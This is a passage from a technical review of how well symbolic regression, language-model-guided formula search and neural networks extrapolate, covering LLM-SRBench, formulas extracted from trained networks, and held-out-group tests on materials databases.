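| uDSR | 0.0003 / 0.0007 | 0.0032 / 0.0015 | 0.33 / 5.46 | 0.050 / 0.18 |
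| E2E | 0.008 / 0.37 | 0.14 / 0.19 | 0.63 / 1.45 | 0.23 / 0.59 |
| NeSymReS | 0.005 / 0.54 | 0.25 / 0.65 | – | 0.79 / 0.64 |

The largest gap is on bacterial growth. PySR fits the training data well there but does no better than predicting the mean outside the training range, while LLM-SR hardly gets worse with either language model. With Mixtral, however, LLM-SR does worse than PySR and uDSR on the second oscillator, and uDSR nearly matches it on the first. The two pre-trained transformers do badly on nearly every out-of-range test.

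Much of LLM-SR's advantage comes from the problem description. Language models can draw on the fact that bacteria grow best at some middle temperature, and LLM-SR used bell-shaped terms for temperature and acidity from its early rounds. A physicist uses the same kind of knowledge to reject a cooling curve that falls below room temperature. On the second oscillator, removing the description raised LLM-SR's error outside the training range from 0.00004 to 0.0071, only slightly better than PySR's 0.0098. The search programs never received a description, so the comparison measures the combined effect of subject knowledge and search method.

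A wrong formula can also have a very low error outside the training range. The true formula for the second oscillator contains the term −5x·e^(0.5x). LLM-SR found the other three terms exactly but returned 5(1 − eˣ) for this one. The two expressions have the same power series up to x², and they differ by 1% at x = 0.5, 18% at x = 2 and 81% at x = 4. The oscillator started at x = 0.5, and its swings during the test were too small to show the difference.

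### Recalling a known law

Language models are trained on physics textbooks, so a model may reproduce a famous law from memory instead of finding it in the data. When Shojaee and colleagues gave LLM-SR the variable names and asked for a formula for the brightness of two interfering light beams, its first answer had the textbook structure, with terms in I₁, I₂ and √(I₁I₂)·cos δ. Across the Feynman problems, LLM-SR often reached a very low error in its first few rounds, while on the new problems its error fell gradually.

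They also measured perplexity, which is lower the more predictable a text is to a language model. It is exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability the model assigns to the i-th of N symbols. If every symbol had a probability of one half, the perplexity would be 2. When Mixtral was given the problem description, the Feynman formulas had a clearly lower perplexity than the invented ones, which suggests that the Feynman formulas were in its training data.

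Recall is useful when the data follow a known law, since the recalled formula extrapolates perfectly once its constants are right. But a memorised law also passes the extrapolation test, so a perfect score on Feynman problems can mislead a scientist with unexplained data, who needs to know whether the method can find a new law.

Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-SRBench*, therefore built a larger benchmark of 239 problems, designed to make recall harder in two ways.

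The 111 problems in LSR-Transform are rearranged Feynman laws. For example, the formula for an oscillator's energy, E = ¼m(ω² + ω₀²)x², becomes a formula for its mass, m = 4E/((ω² + ω₀²)x²). The 100 laws gave 471 candidates. A computer algebra program could not solve 53 of them, and another 307 were too long. That leaves the 111 problems, but the paper also describes a step that drops problems a small language model can solve without data. That step either removed nothing or is not included in these counts.

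The 128 problems in LSR-Synth (129 in the version later papers use) cover chemistry, biology, physics and materials science, and combine textbook terms with invented ones. GPT-4o proposed both kinds of term and judged whether each combination was new, and two experts checked the results. One chemistry example gives the rate of change of a concentration A as −kA² + k₂A²/(βA⁴ + 1), where the first term is standard and the second is invented.

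To test recall, the researchers asked three language models for formulas without showing them any data. The best model found the right structure for 7% of the LSR-Transform problems. On LSR-Synth, only GPT-4o-mini found any correct structures, for 4.5% of the physics problems. These models are small by the standards of late 2026, and each had only five attempts.

*A-SR* (2026), a study of language-model agents that uses LLM-SRBench, warns that recall is still a risk. A rearranged law keeps recognisable parts, and the task description still provides hints. For instance, anyone who knows the energy formula can derive the mass formula above in one line of algebra.

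### Tests at the end of a time series

LSR-Transform has no outside test. Each LSR-Synth dataset has 5,000 evenly spaced points, and the last 500 form the outside test. In chemistry, biology and physics, the training data cover times from 0 to 54 and the outside test covers 54 to 60. In materials, the outside test covers the highest temperatures, roughly 543 to 573 kelvin. In both cases the outside test extends one input by a ninth of its training range, much less than the doubling that Martius and Lampert used.

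Even this overstates the distance for many problems, because time doesn't always enter the formula. Of the 36 chemistry equations, 17 depend only on the concentration A. If A decays as e^(−0.1t), it falls from 1 to 0.0045 during training and from 0.0045 to 0.0025 during the test, so the test extends the range of A by 0.2%. A damped oscillator without an outside force swings less and less, so its final positions and velocities lie inside the training range. The LLM-SR oscillator problems were a harder test because they held out the beginning of the motion.

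LLM-SRBench divides error by the spread of the true values, which can still make these tests look difficult. In the decay example, the rate of change hardly varies near the end, so the spread there is tiny. If a formula's predicted rate is off by 0.0001 everywhere, its normalised error is 0.00002 inside the training range and 2.9 outside.

Shojaee and colleagues found that every method had a higher error outside the training range than inside it, and that LLM-SR had the lowest error in both. The gap between the two errors was larger in chemistry and biology than in physics and materials, which they took as a sign that the fields pose different challenges. Part of the gap may come from how the error is calculated, since reactions and populations often level off towards the end.

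### Structure and accuracy in LLM-SRBench

LLM-SRBench also checks whether a method finds the true formula. GPT-4o compares the method's formula with the true one after removing their constants, and it agreed with human judges in 123 of 130 cases. This check is more lenient than SRBench's because only the structure has to match. *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026) uses the newer GPT-5 as the judge and reports from its logs that the judge sometimes wrongly altered the constants of the true formula.

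The second measure counts a problem as solved if the prediction is within 10% of the true value at every test point. The table gives both measures. For the two methods that use language models, it shows the best result from three language models, which favours these methods over PySR. LaSR is a version of PySR in which a language model also suggests formulas and general ideas about them.

| Right structure / all predictions within 10% | LLM-SR | LaSR | PySR |
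|---|---|---|---|
| LSR-Transform | 32% / 40% | 13% / 50% | 8% / 57% |
| Chemistry | 11% / 67% | 3% / 39% | 0% / 42% |
| Biology | 25% / 58% | 8% / 21% | 0% / 25% |
| Physics | 10% / 36% | 10% / 32% | 5% / 30% |
| Materials | 20% / 88% | 28% / 72% | 0% / 68% |

PySR often predicts accurately without finding the structure. Shojaee and colleagues attribute this to its lack of scientific knowledge, but its settings may also have contributed. They used PySR's default configuration, which combines variables only by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Unless they added other functions, PySR could not have produced terms such as cos(log(A + 1)), which appear throughout the chemistry problems.

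Averaged over the four fields, the methods that found the right structure more often were also more accurate on tests outside the training range. This supports the view that a correct formula extrapolates better, although a stronger language model would probably improve both scores. On the materials problems, however, LaSR found the right structure more often than LLM-SR, while LLM-SR solved more problems when judged by accuracy.

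### Results from 2026

By late 2026 the scores were much higher, and several papers had examined what they measure. *Dictionaries, Not Darwin* (2026) compared ways of using a language model, each limited to 100 calls per problem. Having the model revise earlier formulas, as LLM-SR does, was no better than asking for new formulas independently. A method that collected terms in a dictionary and let an ordinary program choose the best combination had a median error outside the training range about ten million times lower. It used only the training data to build the dictionary and choose the formula. Like LLM-SRBench, the paper reports medians, which don't show how bad the worst failures are.

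The chemistry equations help to explain this success. All but one of the 36 are sums of two or three terms from a list of 11, four standard and seven invented, so someone with that list would have only 220 combinations to try. *Library Reachability in LSR-Synth* (2026) raises the same issue. The benchmark's design makes it unlikely that a model has seen a complete formula before, but a fixed library of terms may already cover that formula. In that case, a high score shows that the method can choose among known parts, but is weaker evidence that it can find laws with an unfamiliar form.

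The strongest result comes from *Coupled Harness--Model Evolution for Scientific Equation Discovery* (2026), which improved a library of search tools over ten rounds. The share of problems solved to within 1% rose from about 64% to 86%, and to 95% when the Bayesian information criterion chose the final formula. These runs used no language model. The starting score of 64% matches that of SR-Scientist, an earlier system in which a trained language model controls a fixed set of tools. The scoring drops 5% of the predictions, presumably the worst, which would hide a formula's failures at a few points.

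The paper also names two other benchmarks as held out while the tools evolved, which suggests that the tools evolved on LLM-SRBench itself. The review *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025) repeats a warning that benchmarks become less useful when researchers optimise their methods for them.

Evidence is mixed on how much harder the outside tests are. In one trial in *RISR* (2026), a language model searching for formulas without the paper's other components solved 10 of 129 problems (7.8%) inside the training range and 12 (9.3%) outside. In October 2026 tests by Wang and colleagues, PySR with a 30-minute budget fell from 99% inside to 70% outside. A method that solves few problems probably solves the ones where it finds the whole formula, which also holds outside the range. On the problems that PySR lost, a close fit over nine tenths of the range did not carry over to the last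 tenth.

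## Formulas extracted from trained networks, compared with the networks themselves

The tests described so far compare networks with formulas that other programs found separately. Researchers can also extract a formula from a network by training the network, then searching for a formula that reproduces what it has learned. In two of four studies that tested such formulas outside the training range, the formula extrapolated much better than its network. In the other two, the results were mixed or poor.

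The procedure usually has four steps:

1. Train a network on the data, preferably one whose structure splits the problem into small parts.
2. Choose input points and record the output of the network, or of one of its parts, at each point.
3. Search for a short formula that fits these recorded pairs.
4. Put the formula in place of the network or the part, and often refit its constants to the original data.

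*Dissipative Lagrangian Neural Networks for the Interpretable Modelling of Passive Mechanical Systems* (2026), which extracts formulas for robot mechanics, recommends running the formula search on the training data or on input points representative of it. The search then has no information about how the network behaves outside the training range.

The network mainly makes the search for a formula easier. Suppose the answer has the form y = f(Σ g(xᵢ)), where the sum is over 100 objects, and there are a billion candidate formulas each for f and g. Searching for both at once means considering 10¹⁸ combinations. If a trained network supplies the intermediate values, a program can search for f and g separately, which leaves only two billion candidates.

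### Recovering forces between particles

Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, applied this idea to graph networks, which model sets of interacting objects. One MLP, the message function, takes the properties of two objects and returns a list of numbers called a message. The network adds up the messages each object receives, and a second MLP, the node function, turns the sum into a prediction for that object. If the objects are particles and the prediction is their acceleration, the messages can play the role of forces.

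They do so only under certain conditions. Suppose the node function N gives the correct total force for any number of neighbours, and ignore mass. With one neighbour, N(m₁) = F₁. With two,

N(m₁ + m₂) = F₁ + F₂ = N(m₁) + N(m₂),

so N has to be linear. If a message has as many components as the force, the messages must equal the forces up to a linear transformation, such as a rotation. If it has many more, the network can spread the force over them in ways that match no simple formula.

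The experiments on simulated particles are consistent with this argument. Networks with 100 unrestricted message components predicted about as well as networks restricted to two or three, with errors of 0.047 and 0.046 for springs in two dimensions. But the search recovered the true force law from all eight restricted networks and from none of the eight unrestricted ones. With 100 components and a penalty that drives most of them towards zero, it succeeded in six of eight cases. Two networks can therefore be equally accurate even if only one yields a formula. Without a network, the search program Eureqa found nothing meaningful in the raw data of six particles.

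### Dark matter in dense regions

Cranmer and colleagues then studied a problem with no known formula. Their data came from a simulation of the universe with 215,854 halos, which are clumps of dark matter. The task was to predict each halo's overdensity δ from the masses, positions and velocities of the halo and its neighbours. Overdensity is the amount by which the local density exceeds the average, divided by the average, so δ = 1 means twice the average density.

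The trained network used only one of its 100 message components. The search gave the formula

δ = C₁ + e/(C₂ + C₃M),  e = Σⱼ (C₄ + Mⱼ)/(C₅ + (C₆rⱼ)^C₇),

where M is the halo's mass, and Mⱼ and rⱼ are the mass and distance of neighbour j. After refitting the seven constants to the data, the average absolute error was 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a formula designed by hand.

The fitted exponent C₇ is about 20, so a neighbour 20% closer than a certain distance gets 99% of full weight, and one 20% further away gets 2%. The sum e is therefore roughly the number and mass of the halos inside a sphere. The hand-designed formula also adds up masses inside a sphere, but with a fixed radius and a different correction for the halo's own mass.

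To test extrapolation, Cranmer and colleagues withheld the 20% of halos with δ above 1 and repeated the whole procedure on the rest. The search returned the same formula, and no constant changed by more than 5%.

| Average absolute error | Training halos (δ up to 1) | Withheld halos (δ above 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 0.0634 | 0.142 |
| Extracted formula | 0.0811 | 0.0892 |

The formula fits the training halos worse than the network does, but its error rises by only 10% on the withheld halos, while the network's error more than doubles.

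This split selects halos by their output, not their inputs, which may have put the network at a particular disadvantage. Halos whose surroundings suggest a δ of about 1 have true values scattered around 1, but the training data contain only those at or below it. A flexible network can learn this artificially low average and bend its predictions downwards near the edge of the training range. The formula has seven constants for the entire range, so it cannot bend only there. For a given halo mass, its prediction rises linearly with e, at a slope determined by the whole training range. A ReLU network also continues in a straight line, but with the slope it has at the edge.

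The evidence comes from one split of one simulation, and the figures are not fully consistent. The formula's two errors in the table average 0.083 over all halos, but the same formula fitted to all halos has a reported error of 0.088, although it should do at least as well. Differences of this size therefore mean little, but the gap between 0.142 and 0.089 is about ten times as large.

Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026), in *SymTorch*, report a similar advantage for the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaotic motion. The equations they extracted from a network predicted better than the network itself.

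### Thirteen networks on doubled ranges

In a larger comparison, Morales and Sheppard (2025, *Decomposable Neural Symbolic Regression*) trained ReLU networks on 10,000 points from each of 13 known formulas, then extracted formulas from the networks with a method called SeTGAP.

SeTGAP varies one input of the trained network at a time, holds the others at random values, and records the output. It repeats this with other fixed values, because a single choice can hide the pattern. For example, sin(x₁/(10x₂)) looks almost like a straight line in x₁ when x₂ is 10. A pre-trained transformer takes all these curves as input and outputs a skeleton, a formula with its constants left unspecified, for the input being varied. SeTGAP then merges the skeletons one input at a time and fits the constants to the original data. The trained network therefore influences the structure of the formula but not its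 final constants.

The test region doubled each input's training range, and every input lay outside that range. The table gives the mean squared error, averaged over ten runs. The last column shows the best of six other methods, including the genetic programming method TaylorGP, which searched for formulas directly in the data.

| True formula | Network | SeTGAP | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
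| E1: 0.61x₀x₁ + 1.1 sin(2.25(x₀ − ⅔)(x₁ − ⅔)) | 431 | 0.12 | 0.37 (PySR) |
| E2: 5.5 + (1 − x₀/4)² + √(x₁ + 10) sin(x₂/5) | 31 | 0.08 | 69 (E2E) |
| E3: 0.15e^(1.5x₀) + 0.5 cos(3x₁) | 21,400 | 10 | 2,070 (PySR) |
| E4: a polynomial with four inputs | 2,869 | 1.6 | <0.0001 (uDSR) |
| E5: sin(x₀ + x₁x₂) + e^(1.2x₃) | 92,900 | 1.0 | 0.05 (PySR) |
| E6: tanh(x₀/2) + x₁ cos(x₂²/5) | 201 | 3.8 | 18 (PySR) |
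| E7: (1 − x₁²)/(sin(2πx₀) + 1.5) | 2,330 | 0.04 | 571 (PySR) |
| E8: x₀⁴/(x₀⁴ + 1) + x₁⁴/(x₁⁴ + 1) | 0.017 | <0.0001 | 0.0003 (PySR) |
| E9: log(2x₁ + 1) − log(4x₀² + 1) | 0.061 | <0.0001 | 0.30 (TaylorGP) |
| E10: sin(x₀e^(x₁)) | 2.4 | 0.0004 | 0 (NeSymReS, uDSR) |
| E11: x₀ log(x₁⁴) | 240 | <0.0001 | 0 (NeSymReS) |
| E12: 1 + x₀ sin(1/x₁) | 4.4 | <0.0001 | 0.007 (uDSR) |
| E13: √x₀ log(x₁²) | 1.4 | <0.0001 | 2.7 (PySR) |

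SeTGAP's formula beat the network it came from on all 13 problems. Some of the networks did very badly. On E6, the network's error was 201, while always predicting 0 would give an error of about 118.

Formulas that came directly from the data did not always beat the networks. On E2, E9 and E13, the network had a lower average error than all six other methods, and across the whole table it had the lower average in 34 of 76 comparisons with another method. However, one failed run can determine which method has the lower average. On E13, PySR's mean of 2.7 and standard deviation of 8.2 are only possible if one run had an error of about 27 and the other nine had almost none.

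On E4, E5, E10 and E11, another method had a lower error than SeTGAP. SeTGAP found the right structure in every run, so its errors came from the constants. E10 and E11 can be written without fitted constants, and NeSymReS wrote them that way and made no error. On E4, uDSR's library already contained every polynomial term in the formula. On E5, one of SeTGAP's formulas multiplied the exponential by 0.999 instead of 1, which adds an error of about 1.3 at the edge of the test range.

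PySR found the right structure in 57 of 130 runs, and never on E8. Its formula for E8, a sum of two tanh terms, still extrapolated well because it levels off near 2, as the true function does.

The E2 and E3 rows of the table should be read with caution. E3 reaches 490,000 on a doubled range, where a network that continued in a straight line would have a mean squared error in the billions. The table gives 21,400, so that test must have covered a narrower range. E2 contains the square root of x₁ + 10, which is undefined when x₁ is below −10, so its test either left out half of x₁'s outer range or used a modified root.

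Noise makes the constants less accurate and the errors larger. When the noise was 5% of the spread of the outputs, SeTGAP's extrapolation error on E5 rose from 0.3 to 231. On E9, SeTGAP produced a wrong formula at the same noise level, with a square root around one of the logarithms. Even so, its error was 0.008, about an eighth of the error of the network trained without noise.

The 13 problems also suit SeTGAP because its transformer can generate all of their skeletons. The transformer was trained on expressions with at most seven operators, and SeTGAP failed on an SRBench++ formula that needs eight for one of its inputs. Morales and Sheppard excluded the Feynman formulas that the transformer could not express, and SeTGAP recovered 61% of the remaining 78.

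The accuracy of the network also affects the extracted formula. In one test, Morales and Sheppard fitted 10 + 5 cos(x²/5), adding five data points per round. SeTGAP found the right structure in round 5, while the network was still inaccurate, but returned wrong formulas in rounds 10 and 15. Every formula they list from round 20 onwards was right.

### Artificial points with labels from a teacher

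A network can also help a formula search by supplying extra training data. In *Can Synthetic Data Improve Symbolic Regression Extrapolation Performance?*, a trained teacher model labels artificial input points, and a student model trains on the real and artificial points together. Teachers and students were of the same four kinds: a tanh network, a random forest, a PySR formula chosen by PySR's score, and a PySR formula chosen by lowest training error.

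To make the artificial points, the researchers estimated how densely the training inputs filled each region, took points from the sparsest tenth, and shifted them by random noise. They added about one artificial point for every nine real ones. They also defined extrapolation by sparseness, so some of their extrapolation points may lie within the training range of every input variable.

The table shows how much the labels changed the RMSE of PySR's formulas on the extrapolation points. A negative number means the labels helped.

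| Dataset | Network labels, formula chosen by score | Network labels, lowest-error formula | Forest labels, formula chosen by score | Forest labels, lowest-error formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AF1 | −39% | −34% | +19% | +35% |
| AF2 | −50% | −48% | −23% | −7% |
| Pollen | −44% | −9% | −25% | +14% |
| Red wine | +31% | +21% | −17% | −16% |
| White wine | +17% | +16% | −16% | −16% |

The network's labels cut the error by up to half on AF1, AF2 and pollen, but raised it by 16% to 31% on the two wine datasets. The forest's labels improved the results on wine but worsened them on AF1. On a sixth dataset, Gurson, labels from all four teachers improved both kinds of formula.

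The results for the other students suggest an explanation. On AF2, training on the forest's labels nearly quadrupled the network's error, while training on the network's labels cut the forest's error by 46%, so the network was evidently the better model there. On red wine the reverse held, with the forest's labels cutting the network's error by 34% and the network's labels raising the forest's by 47%. Labels mostly helped the formulas when they came from the better of these two models. A teacher has no extra information about the sparse regions, so its labels there are only its own estimates, which help only if they fit the data better than the formula's.

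Across all teachers, students and datasets, the extrapolation error fell in 52 of 96 cases, and the improvement was statistically significant in 43. The error fell in about two thirds of the cases where the student was a formula, and in fewer than half of the others. The labels reduced the error on all six datasets when the teacher was the lowest-error formula and the student was a formula chosen by score. The reduction was between 0.7% and 15% on the five datasets in the table. When these roles were reversed, the error doubled on the pollen data.

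The researchers recommend training both with and without artificial points, then choosing the result that does better on held-back points from the dense region. They report that good results there almost always meant good results in the sparse region. Red wine is an exception. With the network's labels, the error of the formula chosen by score fell by 7% in the dense region but rose by 31% in the sparse one.

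### A formula that copied its network only in range

Cybiński, van Zwol and colleagues (2026), in *TetrisCNN for interpretable detection of phases of matter*, describe a case where extraction failed. Their data are snapshots of an array of 64 atoms, each in one of two states, spin up or spin down. Their network reduces each snapshot to a few numbers, such as the average product of neighbouring spins, and a small ordinary network turns these numbers into a prediction.

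In the regression task, the network predicted the strength of the laser field that acts on the atoms. Cybiński and colleagues used PySR to replace the small network with formulas, allowing only sums, multiplication by constants and powers up to the fourth. They fitted the formulas to the network's outputs and tested them on artificial snapshots unlike those in the experiment. They made each family of test snapshots from one pattern by flipping four spins at random. The table gives R² relative to the network's outputs.

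| Formula | Snapshots from the experiment | Disordered snapshots | Aligned snapshots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.82 | −5.9 | −4.8 |
| With a cubic term | 0.91 | −7.1 | −0.04 |
| With further terms | 0.92 | −6.3 | 0.38 |

None of the formulas was at once simple, accurate within the training range and robust on all the artificial snapshots. The linear formula ranked the aligned snapshots in nearly the opposite order from the network. Cybiński and colleagues also tried division and exponentials, but this didn't change the conclusion.

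These scores don't show which model extrapolates better, because the targets are the network's own outputs and the network is also outside its training data. In the dark matter test, the formula's errors on the withheld halos were much lower than the network's, so a good formula need not agree with its network outside the training data. The strongly negative values may also overstate the disagreement, because snapshots that differ by a few spins probably get similar outputs, and small errors are then enough to make R² negative. Most of the formulas' predictions stayed within the range of values seen in the experiment.

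The same study had more success with classification, where the network had to tell an early phase of the experiment from a later one. The formula only had to reproduce the boundary between the two classes, a threshold of 0.387 on the average spin (1 if all spins point up, −1 if all point down). It agreed with the network on every artificial snapshot, but this was an easy test for at least two of the three families. Four flips change the average by at most 0.125, so its magnitude stays at or above 0.875 for aligned snapshots and at or below 0.125 for alternating ones, and neither range is near the threshold. Formulas for the network's full numerical output, rather than just the class, had R² values as low as 0.56 on the aligned snapshots.

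### Where the formula's continuation comes from

Many formulas can closely match a network inside the training range and still differ from one another outside it. An extracted formula's predictions outside that range therefore depend on the extraction step, which favours short formulas and allows only certain operations.

Preferring short formulas usually excludes superfluous terms, because they hardly improve the fit. It also discourages local adjustments, and this probably helped the dark matter formula. But it can remove real effects. On E8, where the true function is nearly 2 over most of the range, TaylorGP once returned the constant 2.

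Extraction replaces the network's straight lines with curves from the list of operations, such as sines and exponentials. This explains SeTGAP's large gains, since its test formulas consist of operations on its list. Nothing suggests that wine quality follows such a formula, and there is no obvious reason why the small network that Cybiński and colleagues copied should resemble a short polynomial. If the list lacks a function that the law needs, the extracted formula is only an approximation. *MorphingNet* (2026), which describes a network that can itself be read as a formula, reports this problem for data generated with the error function, although its formulas were still much more accurate than those of a search program. A user who expects such a function can add it to the list. Knowledge of the subject can also shorten the list. The robot study, for example, uses physics to rule out terms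 before fitting.

Refitting a formula's constants to the original data, as Cranmer and colleagues and Morales and Sheppard did, removes some of the network's errors but cannot correct a wrong structure. When a teacher network supplies the labels, its errors enter the training data, and the search fits them as if they were measurements.

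## Materials data: tests called out-of-distribution that stay inside the training data

Most real measurements, like the wine data in the last section, have no known formula, so a tester has to hold back part of the data. Materials scientists often do this because they want to predict the properties of materials that nobody has made yet. Holding back random points makes the test too easy. According to the review *Artificial intelligence-guided design of high-entropy materials from bulk to nanoscale* (2026), many alloys in a dataset differ only slightly in their proportions, so a random split puts near-identical alloys in both the training and test data.

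A common test holds out every material that shares a label, such as all those that contain magnesium or all cubic crystals. Martius and Lampert similarly held out the heaviest elements in their X-ray data. In many of these tests, the held-out materials lie among the training data, so the model isn't extrapolating, even though researchers call the tests out-of-distribution.

### Unseen labels and unfamiliar combinations

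Suppose a model describes each chemical element by two numbers: its electronegativity, which measures how strongly its atoms attract electrons, and its covalent radius in picometres, about half the length of a typical bond.

| Element | Electronegativity | Radius |
|---|---|---|
| Lithium | 0.98 | 128 |
| Aluminium | 1.61 | 121 |
| Scandium | 1.36 | 170 |
| Average of these three | 1.32 | 140 |
| Magnesium | 1.31 | 141 |

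If the training data contain the first three elements but no magnesium, the label "magnesium" is new to the model. But magnesium's two numbers are almost exactly the averages of the other three elements' numbers, so a prediction for magnesium is interpolation.

A point can also be within the range of each property and still be far from the data. Electronegativity runs from below 1 to nearly 4, and the radius from 31 to over 200 picometres. An imaginary element with an electronegativity of 3.5 and a radius of 200 would be within both ranges. But large atoms attract electrons weakly, and the four elements with an electronegativity above 3 all have radii of about 100 or less, so the imaginary element would be far from every real one.

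Models that nearly agree on the training data can give different predictions at a point where each input is within its training range but the combination is far from any in training. Suppose two inputs x₁ and x₂ both run from 0 to 10 in training but never differ by more than 1. The formulas x₁ + x₂ and 2x₁ also differ by at most 1 on the training data. At x₁ = 9 and x₂ = 1 they give 10 and 18, although both input values are common in training. Checking each input's range separately would not show that this point is outside the training data.

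### Seven hundred held-out groups

Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024), in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, ran more than 700 held-out-group tests on three databases: JARVIS (76,000 materials), the Materials Project (146,000) and OQMD (about a million). They mainly predicted the formation energy, the energy change per atom when a compound forms from its pure elements. The correct values came from quantum-mechanical calculations.

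Each test held out every material that contained a certain element, contained any element from a certain row or column of the periodic table, or had a certain crystal symmetry. Groups with fewer than 200 materials did not count. There were five models, none of which returns a formula:

- a random forest
- XGBoost, which adds up many decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones
- a neural network that reads features of the electron density
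- ALIGNN, a graph network that treats atoms as connected objects
- LLM-Prop, a language model that reads a text description of the crystal.

On Materials Project data, ALIGNN had an R² above 0.95 in 85% of the tests that held out one element, and XGBoost did in 68%. Tests that held out a symmetry were easier. ALIGNN's R² was above 0.95 for every space group, the finest of the three symmetry classifications, and above 0.98 for 88% of them.

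The R² threshold of 0.95 is lenient here. On a random split, ALIGNN's R² was 0.996. If the outputs are equally spread out, a drop to 0.95 makes the typical error 3.5 times as large. A test can therefore count as a success even though the held-out group was clearly harder than ordinary test points. In the journal version, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2025) describe performance as good on "many" tasks, instead of "most" as in the 2024 abstract.

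Boosted trees give flat predictions outside their training range, so XGBoost's good results suggest that most of the held-out materials were probably not far outside it. The reason is how the models represent elements. XGBoost received up to 273 numbers per material, many based on attributes such as electronegativity, for which magnesium's value falls between those of other elements. LLM-Prop reads each element as a separate symbol, which doesn't show that magnesium is similar to aluminium. It did worst in most of the held-out-element tests, despite good results on random splits. Fu, Omee and Hu (2024), in *Physical Encoding Improves OOD Performance in Deep Learning Materials Property Prediction*, likewise found that describing elements by physical attributes instead of arbitrary labels improved predictions for held-out materials.

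Models can score well on held-out elements even when the dataset is small. Li, Rubungo and colleagues selected about 1,200 structures made only of the six neighbouring metals from chromium to copper. When they held out one metal at a time, XGBoost's R² was between 0.87 and 0.93, compared with 0.93 on a random split. The lowest score was for copper, the last of the six.

In *Accelerated discovery of multi-elemental reverse water-gas shift catalysts using extrapolative machine learning approach* (2023), researchers used tree models to find working catalysts containing elements absent from the training data. They call this extrapolation from the viewpoint of materials science, but interpolation in terms of the elements' attributes.

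Symmetry labels separate materials even less. A slight distortion turns a cubic crystal into a tetragonal one, so removing all cubic crystals from the training data still leaves near-copies behind.

The models did badly on a few nonmetals, mainly hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen. Some R² values for hydrogen and fluorine were negative. ALIGNN consistently overestimated the energies of hydrogen compounds, though its predictions had a correlation of 0.7 with the true values. A linear correction could remove much of this error, but fitting it would take some labelled hydrogen compounds, much as Sahoo and colleagues needed 40 outside points to choose a formula. The random forest, the weakest model on the random split of this database, came first or second on all three elements.

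### Checking whether training data cover the test points

Li, Rubungo and colleagues used the models' representations of the test materials to find out which were really outside the training data. ALIGNN turns each material into a list of numbers before making its prediction, and for the tree models the researchers used the descriptors as the list. They used a program called UMAP to reduce these lists to points on a two-dimensional map, keeping similar materials close together. They then estimated the density of training points around each test point and counted the test point as covered if the density was above 0.001.

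| Held-out group | Database | Share covered by training data | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains magnesium | JARVIS | 76% | Much lower on the uncovered part |
| Contains oxygen | JARVIS | 13% | Above 0.9 if covered, near 0 if not |
| Contains hydrogen | OQMD | 13% | 0.8 if covered |
| Contains any element from the fifth row | Materials Project | 93% | – |
| Five or more elements | Materials Project | 92% | – |

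The last row bears on a well-known claim from *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (2023), in which Merchant, Batzner and colleagues reported that their large graph networks had "emergent out-of-distribution capabilities", including on materials with more than four different elements. Li, Rubungo and colleagues found that training materials with at most four elements each already cover nearly all such materials. ALIGNN's error was lower on them than on ordinary test points, and it fell steadily as the training set grew, without the sudden improvement that "emergent" usually implies.

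Coverage is only a rough guide to accuracy. Materials in dense regions had lower errors on average, but some still had large errors. UMAP distorts long distances when it flattens many dimensions into two, and the coverage figures depend on the chosen threshold of 0.001. Coverage was measured for five tests, so the conclusion that most of the 700 stay inside the training data also relies on the good scores in the others.

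### More data and longer training

For held-out groups that the training data mostly covered, such as materials with five or more elements, the error kept falling with more data and longer training. For groups the training data did not cover, the error usually stopped falling or rose.

With fluorine held out of JARVIS, XGBoost's error on fluorine compounds fell for the first 20 rounds of training and then rose, while its error on ordinary test points kept falling. On the Materials Project, growing the training set from 100 to 100,000 structures made ALIGNN's already bad predictions for fluorine compounds worse. The largest effect was on OQMD, where ALIGNN's average error on hydrogen compounds became five times as large when the training set grew from 10,000 to a million structures without hydrogen. The errors centred on zero for the model trained on 1% of the data and shifted upwards for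 the models trained on more.

Li, Rubungo and colleagues describe this as overfitting to the training region but do not identify its cause. More data from that region determine the function there more precisely but do not directly constrain its values for hydrogen compounds. A user who judged progress on ordinary test points would see steady improvement and miss the fivefold increase.

### Held-out groups in 2026

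*MOOD* (Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng, November 2026), a follow-up using different properties and models, found the same problem with out-of-distribution labels. It split materials by 15 rules, such as oxides versus non-oxides, and held out the smaller group each time. Across five properties and four graph networks, the error was higher on the held-out group than on ordinary test points in only 153 of 264 settings (58%). Some rules held out highly symmetric crystals, which tend to lie near the centre of the training data. In several settings, these crystals were closer to the centre than a random sample of ordinary materials.

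Yu and colleagues also tested 15 methods that score how unfamiliar a material looks in a network's internal representation, including density estimates like those behind the coverage check. They measured how often a held-out material scored as more unfamiliar than an ordinary one, where guessing gives 50%. The best method averaged 53%. The tests may partly explain this low score, because no method can pick out held-out materials that are not unusual.

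The networks also contribute. For three of the five properties, even a classifier trained on examples from both groups could not use the network's representation to distinguish the two groups. A network can discard differences that it doesn't need for its training task, so its representations of new and familiar materials can overlap. A coverage check on those representations then counts the new materials as covered, whether or not the predictions are right. Still, when the researchers left out the materials that scored as most unfamiliar, eight of the methods removed large errors better than chance. These methods achieved at most 37% of the improvement possible with perfect knowledge of the errors.

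*Benchmarking GNNs for OOD Materials Property Prediction with Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) proposes a stricter test that groups materials by the immediate surroundings of their atoms, because groups based on overall structure may leave similar materials in the training data. Holding out an element can also be a hard test when a model has to be very precise. *Transfer Learning from Homogeneous to Heterogeneous* (2026) describes a pre-trained model that was trained further on molybdenum alloys. Its average energy error was 77 millielectronvolts per atom for alloying elements completely absent from this further training, and 20 for elements that were partly included. XGBoost had a similar error (78) on a random split of the Materials Project, but the materials there differ much more from one another than alloys that are mostly molybdenum.

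### Linear models with a single feature

None of these studies tests whether a simple formula would do better. *Interpretable models for extrapolation in scientific machine learning* (Muckley, Saal and colleagues, 2023) compared linear models with black-box models on nine datasets of 158 to 4,175 rows. Six covered materials or molecules, and the other three covered fish weight, aerofoil noise and abalone age.

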